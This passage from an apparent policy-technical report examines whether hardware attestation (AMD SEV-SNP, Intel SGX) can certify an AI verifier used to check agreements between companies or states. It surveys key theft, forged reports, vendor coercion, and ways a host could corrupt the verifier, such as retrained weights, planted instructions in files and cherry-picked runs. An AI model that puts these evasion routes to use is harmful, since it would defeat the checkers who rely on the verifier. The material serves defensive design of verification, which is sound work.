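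The library's VcekNotRevoked function ignores the VCEK certificate it receives and checks the intermediate key instead. Its name could easily lead a programmer to believe that it tests the chip's own key. The library also skips the revocation check unless the programmer turns it on. Asad and colleagues advise checkers to consult the revocation list to make sure that the VCEK hasn't been revoked, but the list can't show that.

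AMD could also cut off a chip with a stolen key by refusing requests for its VCEK certificate, which AMD's key service generates on request. AMD's specification describes no such refusal. Where checkers accept certificates from the host, a refusal would take effect slowly, because each certificate is valid for seven years and anyone can download one in advance. A checker that always downloads its own certificates would notice the refusal at its next check.

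AMD seems to have revoked nothing after TEE.fail or BadFuse. It planned no mitigations for TEE.fail, and it told Shen and Qin that BadFuse required no action.

### The checker's own list, and old copies of the vendors' lists

AMD can't put a single chip on its revocation list, and Intel lists only keys it knows are compromised, so the checker of an AI verifier needs its own deny list of processor identifiers. An entry takes effect immediately, without any action by the vendor. It blocks reports signed with a stolen VCEK or PCK, because the forger can't change the identifier in the vendor's certificate. The list can't block a stolen VLEK, because that key's certificate contains no chip identifier.

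A checker that accepts only listed machines can remove a suspect machine from its list. The agreement should allow this without the host's consent, because otherwise the host could keep a compromised machine on the list.

The vendors' lists remain useful for thefts unknown to the checker, but only if its copy is current. Every list gives a date for the next update, and checking software often keeps its copy until then, as Google's code does. If AMD revoked an intermediate key the day after a download, the checker would miss the revocation until its copy expired. Google's code also returns a special error when it can't fetch the list, so a program can choose to accept the report anyway. This is called failing open, and it keeps a busy service running through a network fault. An AI verifier's checker can instead wait until the network works again.

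Data centres with Intel machines often run a caching service that stores Intel's certificates locally. Intel's *API Specification for PCCS* includes a request for the revocation list, which the service can answer from its own copy, so the checker shouldn't rely on a cache that the host operates.

Software from Anjuna, a confidential computing company, normally consults AMD's revocation list during attestation and rejects any report with a revoked certificate, according to Anjuna's *Attestation verification configuration*. For checkers without an internet connection, Anjuna's *Verifying AMD SEV-SNP attestation in an air-gapped environment* has the operator install the certificates on the host and load the revocation list into the checking software. This arrangement also works when the host is under suspicion, because the host can't alter AMD's signed certificates but could supply an old list.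 The offline checker still learns of a revocation only when someone loads a new copy of the list.

### Factory reset and re-enrolment

Patching a machine is enough when the new firmware closes the flaw and gives the machine a key that the attacker can't compute. If a chip's root seed has leaked, the owner has to retire the chip. If someone has copied an Intel server's PCK with an interposer, the server can still get new keys, but no patch stops an interposer from copying those too.

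Elod, who asked on Intel's forum how to recover from a stolen PCK, also wanted to know whether recovery requires a full TCB recovery, which would mean waiting for Intel. Intel's guide to servers with several processors suggests that it doesn't. On these servers the PCK comes from random platform keys that all the processors share. Each processor encrypts a copy of them with its own built-in key, and the BIOS stores the encrypted copies. Xeon Scalable servers do this even with only one processor installed. The owner can replace the platform keys through an SGX factory reset:

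1. The owner selects the reset in the BIOS, which deletes the stored copies.
2. When the server restarts, the microcode finds no keys and generates new random ones for the current firmware level and all lower levels.
3. The microcode also creates a platform manifest, which contains information about the processors, a signature from each of them, and the new keys in a form that only the registration service can decrypt.
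4. The owner sends the manifest to Intel's registration service, which checks that every processor is genuine and that Intel hasn't revoked it.
5. Intel records the server and can then issue certificates for its new PCKs.

The thief can't work out the new PCK from the old one. But the reset doesn't revoke the old certificate, so the thief can keep forging quotes under the server's old identity until Intel adds the certificate to its revocation list or the checker refuses the old identifier. The server gets a new Platform Instance ID and should get a new PPID. The checker has to update its list of accepted machines, and the owner has to sign a new ownership endorsement. Data that SGX enclaves encrypted with the old keys becomes unreadable, so the owner should move it before the reset.

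Intel can also prevent re-enrolment by revoking the certificate it issues for each processor's separate registration key. The registration service then refuses any new server that contains that processor. SGX would still run there, but without a PCK certificate the server couldn't produce an acceptable quote.

A server can keep its identity when its processors change. With Intel's approval, a newly added processor receives the existing platform keys. The PCK certificate has a flag that shows whether a server allows this. For the AI verifier, the owner should turn this feature off in the BIOS. A new processor then forces new keys and a new identifier, which the checker will notice.

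If the host is under suspicion, inspectors should examine and seal the memory slots before they watch the reset, because a host with an interposer could copy the new PCK too. They can then start the server from their own disk, read the manifest and send it to Intel themselves. Intel's reply contains the new PPID, so they don't have to rely on the host for it. Servers that start through TBOOT, a loader that measures the start-up process, have to start once without it for this step. That start goes unmeasured, which is another reason for inspectors to be present.

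AMD has no equivalent of the factory reset. A chip's root seed is permanent, and new keys come only with new firmware. To readmit an AMD machine after a firmware flaw, the checker raises its minimum firmware version and downloads the new certificate. For MilanLaunchy, Shen and Qin report that AMD also advises rewriting the start-up firmware with an official image. This removes any altered firmware but doesn't help if someone has already copied the root seed.

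### Reports already accepted

An AMD report contains no date. The certificate's start date doesn't help, because AMD sets it to one day before it generates the certificate, which may be long after the chip signed the report. The checker therefore has to record when it sent its random value and when the answer arrived, because the report was signed between those times. It should also keep the report, the certificates and the revocation lists it used.

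With these records, the checker can separate the reports that arrived before a theft was possible from the rest. The cutoff should be the last date on which the checker had good reason to believe the key was safe. An attack's publication date is the wrong cutoff, because the host may have discovered the attack years earlier.

The AI verifier's finding may be true even if the report is doubtful. If the host still has the records, the checker can ask for another run on a sound machine. If the host sent a hash of the records with the original finding, the checker can use it to confirm that they are the same ones. This works even if the original report was forged, because the checker has had the hash since it received the finding.

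The agreement has to require the host to keep its records long enough. BadFuse became public about five years after Milan went on sale, so a host that could delete its records after two years would have had nothing left to check. Another run can't protect secrets that the checker already sent to the machine, such as test questions or the key to encrypted model weights, so the checker has to assume that the host has them.

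### Case 1: a PCK from one server

Suppose that on March 1 inspectors examine an Intel server, seal it and watch the host reset its keys. The seals are intact on June 10, but one is broken on September 5. Assuming that nobody could have replaced a seal unnoticed, the PCK could have been copied only after the June visit.

The checker still accepts reports it received between March 1 and June 10. It sets aside later reports and permanently refuses the old identifier, even though some of those reports may be genuine. On September 20 the inspectors examine the server again, fit new seals and watch another reset. From that day, once Intel has registered the new keys, the checker can accept new reports that contain the new identifier.

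Without the seals and the first reset, there would be no date to count from. The host could have copied the PCK on the day the server first had it, so no report signed under that PCK would be acceptable.

### Case 2: a root seed from one Milan chip

Suppose a Milan chip's root seed appears on the internet in October 2026. The leak shows that someone had extracted the seed by then, but not when. The seed has been the same since AMD made the chip, so the thief could have signed any report from the chip, whatever its firmware version. The checker should refuse the chip permanently and stop trusting any of the chip's past reports.

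A cloud customer who trusts its provider may be able to keep relying on some of the reports. If the provider bought the chip new and has logs showing that an intruder first got in on August 1, reports received before then are probably sound. Reports from the provider's other Milan chips are also acceptable if the intruder didn't reach those machines. But if the provider uses VLEKs, the customer can't tell which chip signed a report, and the intruder may have been able to decrypt the VLEK as well.

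An AI verifier running on the host's own machine cannot accept any past report from the chip, because the host could have extracted the seed at any time.

### Case 3: a flaw in boot code shared by a whole generation

When AMD disclosed the firmware-decryption flaw in Milan's boot ROM in November 2021, the root seed still seemed safe from software attacks. At that point, a checker could raise the minimum bootloader version and keep accepting reports from newer versions. It had to doubt reports from older versions, even those received before the disclosure, because the flaw had been in the chips from the start.

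BadFuse removed this distinction in 2026, because it exposes the keys for every version. If the host is under suspicion, no Milan report is acceptable, whatever its version or date, even if it was reasonable to accept in 2022.

AMD could make the same decision for everyone by revoking Milan's intermediate key. But that would end attestation even for cloud customers who trust their providers and have good reason to keep using Milan. Revoking Genoa's intermediate key would also affect Siena, because the two share certificates.

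Intel's intermediate certificates aren't specific to a processor generation, so revoking one to withdraw a single generation would also shut out servers of other generations. Intel would instead have to revoke the affected PCK certificates individually or lower the status of that processor type in its TCB levels. Checkers that use Intel's default setting could receive the new levels a year late.

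## Whether a forged report could certify a modified AI verifier

A host state that owns the machine can run an altered AI verifier, or none at all, and send the checker a forged report that passes every check. Published attacks already allow this on Intel's servers, and on AMD's Turin servers until they receive AMD's fix for Mior. But the host may not need a forgery, because a genuine report can leave out the part of the verifier that the host changed.

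### What the host could change

The AI verifier is a model plus the software and settings around it. A host that wants a clean finding could tamper with any of five parts.

| Part | A change that would help the host | Does the launch measurement cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrain the model to overlook certain violations | Usually not, because they are too large for the launch image |
| Instructions to the model | Tell it to treat unclear cases as compliant | Only if the measured files contain them or check their hash |
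| Inference software, which runs the model | Replace the model's answer with "compliant" | Only if the measured files contain it or check its hash |
| Input filter, which selects and prepares the records | Drop incriminating records | Not if it runs on the host's own server |
| Settings | Let the model open only a few records | Only if they are among the measured start-up options |

Start-up options and environment variables can change how a program behaves without changing the program, and they are easy to leave out of the measurement. According to Gloria Z, the security company Trail of Bits found that incomplete measurement was a major source of weaknesses in WhatsApp's private AI service. Gloria Z thinks gaps of this kind may be the most likely way for attestation to fail.

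*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype close to this report's opening case. The host keeps its files on its own server. A program in a TEE uses an AI model to list, search and open those files, and it answers each of the checker's questions with true, false, unsure or error. The measurement covers the program, its instructions and the filter that restricts it to those four answers, because they are all in one 86-megabyte package, which all parties can inspect.

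The host sets how many questions the checker may ask and how many file requests the model may make for each. Very low limits would cripple the verifier without altering it. When Rowstron tested the system on its own code, even checking whether a particular folder existed took two requests, and harder questions took 66 to 159 over several rounds. The signed report includes the limits, so the checker can refuse a session whose limits are too low.

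In one version of the design, a small model runs inside the TEE. In the other, the program sends what it has read to a more capable model over the internet, using an account that the host provides. A genuine report for the second version doesn't cover the model's weights, so the checker has to trust the company that runs the model to have used the right one. If that company is in the host's country, the state could order it to substitute another model without anyone having to forge a report.

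Rowstron tested only the second version, on a desktop processor without SEV and with simulated attestation. The test shows how well a model can answer such questions, but not whether a host could deceive the checker.

### How to get the weights into the report

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the software loads the weights after launch and hashes them inside the TEE. The report contains that hash along with the hashes of the test code, the test data and the result. In later sessions, the software checks the weights against the agreed hash and stops if they differ. To use other weights, a host would have to change this software, which would change the launch measurement.

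The prototype ran a small version of Llama 3.1 on Amazon's Nitro, without a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. That price would be affordable for a verifier used a few times a year, but at 1.84 tokens a second, producing a million tokens would take about six days.

Schnabl and colleagues stored the model's weights with less precision to fit it into memory, which is also a modification, though an innocent one. The smaller model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the more precise version, which ran on a graphics processor. The researchers do the conversion inside a TEE, which signs a report containing the hashes of both versions. The report shows which model the smaller one was made from, but the parties should still test the version that will do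 the inspecting.

A badly designed hash can miss a change in the weights. Gloria Z warns against hashing a model's numbers without specifying how they fit together, as a company might do to hide the model's design. Suppose a tiny model consists of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a two-by-two grid, and the hash covers only the list. Software that fills the grid row by row turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 7), while software that fills it column by column gets (4, 6), and the hash is the same in both cases. A change can also go undetected if the software checks the weights on disk and loads them afterwards, because the host can swap the file in between.

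### Cheating with the agreed verifier

A host can also get the answer it wants from an unmodified verifier, for example by running it repeatedly. Gloria Z points out that a report covers one virtual machine and contains no information about others on the same hardware. A host could start twenty copies of the agreed verifier, give each the checker's random value, and forward only the most favourable finding with its genuine report.

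This works only if the answers vary between runs. Rowstron asked the system the same five questions about each of 21 published codebases twice, attaching the wrong research paper the second time. Three of the questions were only about the code, so the paper shouldn't have mattered, yet 18 of those 63 answers changed. The verifier could prevent this by deriving all its random choices from the checker's value and doing its arithmetic in an exactly repeatable way, so that every run gives the same finding.

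The host could also plant instructions to the model in its own files. Rowstron considers this impossible to prevent, since the model has to read the files, and relies on evidence instead. Before the session, the host commits to a list of file hashes. The host and the verifier then both sign a running hash of everything they exchange, so a planted instruction might work but would leave signed evidence.

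However, only the host can decrypt the detailed log, so the checker needs a court or a contract to make the host open it. Two companies could go to court, but two rival states would have to write the right to see the log into their agreement.

The simplest method is to leave out incriminating records. The list of hashes stops the host from altering a file partway through, but the list may be incomplete. In Rowstron's design, the host's server also runs the searches. If the server hides a file from the results, the verifier can notice only if the verifier later opens that file for another reason. Inspectors would have to compare the list with evidence from elsewhere, such as the other party's records of a transaction.

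### What a forgery takes

A careful checker can close most of these gaps. To present a false report, the host would then need a stolen key, a signer it has subverted or misled, outdated firmware, or a report from another machine.

| Route | What a host state needs | Reported cost | What the checker would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, Intel | Control of the server's operating system and a passive interposer | Under $1,000 and a few minutes | A correct report with the right chip identifier |
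| Stolen key, AMD | On Milan, control of the server's software; on Genoa and Turin, a method that nobody has published | Free code for Milan; unknown for the others | The same |
| Misled signer, Intel | Control of the server's software and a DDRop interposer | $159 in parts | The same |
| Misled signer, AMD | Control of the server's software and a flaw that AMD hasn't fixed | Little or no special equipment | The same, until AMD fixes the flaw and the checker raises its minimum |
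| Outdated firmware | A known flaw and a delayed update | Nothing | An old version, if the checker reads the right fields and uses a current list |
| Another machine | A second server with the agreed verifier and doctored records | The price of a server | A different chip identifier, unless the report has a VLEK signature |

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes once the attacker has the interposer and a modified operating system. The Ritual engineer's essay says 15 minutes, but either is short enough for one unobserved visit. None of the costs would deter a state, or even a small company. The host's main obstacles are inspectors who watch the machine, employees who might talk, and fixes that arrive before the host has finished.

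Using outdated firmware or a second machine is a poor way to fool a careful checker. On an Intel server, a host would probably steal the signing key instead, which requires physical access to the hardware only once. On AMD's Turin processors, it would have to mislead the signer for each forged report.

Under Rowstron's design, a host could forge the verifier's answers without the attestation key. The verifier signs its answers with a key it creates at startup, and a host with an interposer could steal that key while keeping the genuine report. If the host could also forge the report, it could replace the verifier's key in the report with its own. It would then hold both keys that sign the session log, so the log would no longer be evidence of anything.

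### An order to the chip vendor

A state may also be able to order a chip vendor in its jurisdiction to help, a fifth route that requires no access to the machine. No case of this is known. The argument is based on what vendors can do, and it applies however well they have built their chips.

AMD can compute any chip's VCEK, so a government could order it to hand over the key of the one chip on the checker's list. A report forged with that key would match the chip's ordinary certificate. Intel could likewise hand over a PCK. Resetting the server's keys in front of inspectors wouldn't prevent this, because Intel receives the new keys at registration.

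The government could instead order the vendor to certify a new key under the listed chip's identifier. There would then be two certificates with different public keys for the same chip and firmware version, and a checker that had recorded the chip's public key during an inspection would notice the difference. If the vendor had computed the chip's real key, the public keys would match and the checker would see no difference.

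*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a chip designer that abuses its authority to sign updates. Such a designer could also forge a report by signing firmware that measures one verifier and reports another. The report would show an acceptable version number and be signed with the chip's genuine key.

AMD and Intel are both based in the United States, so if the United States is the host, the other party has to consider this route. A Chinese host couldn't use it with these vendors, but it could attack the machine in its own building. A dishonest checker could also use the vendor's help. The United States could obtain a forged report in which the verifier on a Chinese machine finds a violation, and China would have no technical way to prove to other countries that the report was false. A host therefore also has a reason to reject signed reports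 as proof.

A vendor would have strong commercial reasons to resist a government that wanted it to sign a false report, since exposure would damage its business everywhere. A law that lets a government demand records also doesn't necessarily let it order a company to sign something false. Still, Cankaya expects in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that rival states won't trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

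Inspecting a chip can't show who else has its key. Harack, Trager and colleagues also point out, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart a random sample, which could reveal a hidden circuit. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny irregularities in the silicon, so the vendor doesn't have to install one. The vendor then couldn't keep a copy, but it would still issue the certificates. The checker would also have to record each chip's public key in person.

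### How much a second vendor helps

If one vendor's chip may be compromised, the parties could run the verifier on an AMD machine and an Intel machine and accept the finding only if both reports pass and the two findings agree. The host would then have to deceive the checker about both machines.

Suppose each machine has a 10% chance of a compromise that the checker doesn't detect. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real chance. If the two compromises are independent, the chance of both is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

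They are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that 5 of each machine's 10 percentage points come from a common cause that compromises both machines at once. The remaining risk q of each machine has to bring its total back to 10%:

10% = 5% + 95% × q, so q is about 5.26%

chance that both fail = 5% + 95% × q², or about 5.3%

The second vendor has then only about halved the risk. The result depends mostly on how much of the risk the machines share.

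| Risk from the common cause | Chance that both machines are compromised |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.8% |
| 5 percentage points | 5.3% |
| 9 percentage points | 9.0% |

A single cause could compromise both machines. The interposer attack by Chuang and colleagues exploits the same weakness in both vendors' memory encryption, although it yielded an attestation key only on Intel. The two vendors also answer to the same government, and one host may have both machines in its building. Nor would the compromises be random, because that host will look for a way to attack both machines before it decides to cheat.

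A second machine is worth more if it differs in these respects, for example if it is in another country and uses a processor from a vendor there. Cankaya likewise calls for processors that check each other to have parts from separate suppliers and software with little code in common.

Schnabl and colleagues note that running an audit on several vendors' technologies makes the result more trustworthy but the data less safe, because one broken TEE is enough to leak it. In the example with a 5-point common cause, adding the second machine raises the chance that at least one is compromised from 10% to 14.7%. If the machines are on the host's premises, the risk falls on the checker, because the host already has its own records but the checker's secret test questions would be on both machines.

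### What proposals for agreements between states assume

Baker and colleagues propose verifying agreements between states through six largely independent layers, rather than relying on a report alone. One layer is confidential computing in AI chips. The others are devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers think each layer could verify compliance by itself if states fully developed it. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the chip layer, partly because of untrusted suppliers and surroundings. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers and companies found in 2024 in the two vendors' confidential computing and related security technologies.

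One of their objections is weaker for the AI verifier. They consider thousands of AI chips in ordinary use, where a flaw in the silicon could mean replacing millions of chips. They estimate that 4 million of Nvidia's H100s would cost $120 billion. An agreement may need only a handful of AI verifiers, so the parties could choose slower but more secure hardware and replace it when someone breaks it.

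Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose something close to the opening case, in which a TEE hashes a model's weights and code and signs the result so that inspectors can confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They call this mostly solved in principle, but warn that Nvidia didn't design its confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. They were also unsure how hard it would be to subvert existing hardware. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 have since shown that subverting server processors is cheap. Scher and Thiergart suggest having inspectors watch the tests in person instead, which would also work for an AI verifier.

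Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about existing confidential computing. They would use it alongside network hardware that records hashes of the traffic, so that the two kinds of evidence have different roots of trust. But they assume that both parties inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. This would make it very hard to attach an interposer, but it wouldn't protect against an order to the vendor or software attacks by the machine's operator.

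Gloria Z thinks the main obstacle is that outsiders can't audit the hardware and have to trust a few vendors with its keys. She considers the other security problems numerous but fixable, and hopes for open chip designs such as OpenTitan. AMD's record partly supports her view, because its published documentation helped researchers find flaws and AMD then fixed most of them.

But open designs would take years to reach large server processors, and they wouldn't remove the risk from physical access, because a fully documented chip with the same memory encryption would have the same leak. For a decision in 2026, the more important obstacle depends on the host. If the host is the vendor's home state, the vendor's keys are a problem even with guards around the machine. For any other host, physical possession is the greater concern.

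Cankaya concludes that rival states should stop trying to build chips that both trust. Each party would use processors it trusts, and no result would leave the system until the processors agreed. Only simple optical parts, such as fibre splitters, would need joint inspection. The plan doesn't have to be impossible to defeat, as long as cheating is likely enough to be detected.

### Whether the risk of discovery is enough

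The deterrence argument comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied adversaries that cheat only if they expect to get away with it. Such an adversary won't cheat if

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

The checker doesn't need perfect security to deter a host from cheating. If a violation is worth 10 units to the host and the penalty for getting caught is 100, a detection chance above 10% is enough. Cankaya calculates that if 1% of a host's records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

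That calculation assumes that a check always recognises a false record. Checking the signature never exposes a well-forged report, however often the checker repeats it. If each check had a 1% chance of recognising a false record that it examined, 300 checks would find one only about 3% of the time. To deter forgery, the checks have to use evidence that doesn't depend on the signing key.

The numbers are less favourable for the AI verifier because it produces few findings. Suppose it reports four times a year, the host forges one report, and the parties repeat one randomly chosen run on a machine the host doesn't control. They have a 25% chance of picking the run with the forged report, so the penalty for getting caught has to be more than four times the host's gain to deter it.

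According to Cankaya, the weak point of the argument is that a mismatch doesn't prove cheating, since a software bug or a random memory error could also cause one. If the host can explain away half of all mismatches, the effective chance of detection in the example falls to 12.5%, and the penalty has to exceed eight times the gain from cheating. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, so the parties need to settle in advance how to investigate a mismatch and what the host must disclose at each stage.

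The host can also buy the same model of server, practise the attack in secret, and act only when it works every time. Cankaya answers that the host would still have to get past every layer of detection at once, on every attempt. This is true of evidence that the parties collect each time, such as repeated runs. But once the host has stolen the key, it can forge more reports without having to get past a seal or a camera again.

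The prospect that someone will later discover a flaw deters cheating less than one might expect. If researchers publish a flaw five years after a machine went into use, the other party learns that the host could have cheated, but not whether it did.

The penalty is the least certain part of the formula. Companies can write damages into a contract and have a court enforce them. Between states, the main penalty may be that the other side leaves the agreement and resumes what it had given up. If the host has gained a lasting lead by then, this does it little harm. The argument is therefore convincing when cheating brings small gains over a long time, and weak when a single undetected violation could be decisive.

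### When a report is enough

The right decision depends on the stakes and on who has the machine. The table assumes that the checker follows the whole procedure, that the report covers the weights and settings, and that the processor is newer than Milan.

| Stakes | Who holds the machine | What suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial privacy | A large cloud company with no interest in the result | A report alone |
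| A contract between companies | A cloud company that neither party controls | A report plus evidence that the machine belongs to that company |
| A contract between companies | The host | A report plus inspections, some repeated runs and agreed damages |
| An agreement between states | A neutral site that both guard | A report plus repeated runs on separately sourced hardware |
| An agreement between states | The host, with both sides monitoring the machine continuously | A report plus repeated runs elsewhere |
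| An agreement between states | The host alone | No report suffices |
| An agreement between states, one of which can give orders to the chip vendor | Anyone | No report from that vendor's chips suffices as the main evidence for the other state |

If no attestation report is sufficient, the checker should give the AI verifier's finding the same weight as a statement from the host. Other evidence could include repeated runs, hardware in joint custody, or zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a calculation correct without revealing the data.

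A report is still worth requesting in these cases. It catches honest mistakes, such as a technician loading last year's weights, and Schnabl and colleagues list this as a benefit of their system. It also makes cheating harder to excuse. A host that has run the wrong model can blame an error, but if investigators find a forged report, the host would have to claim that an intruder had stolen its key.
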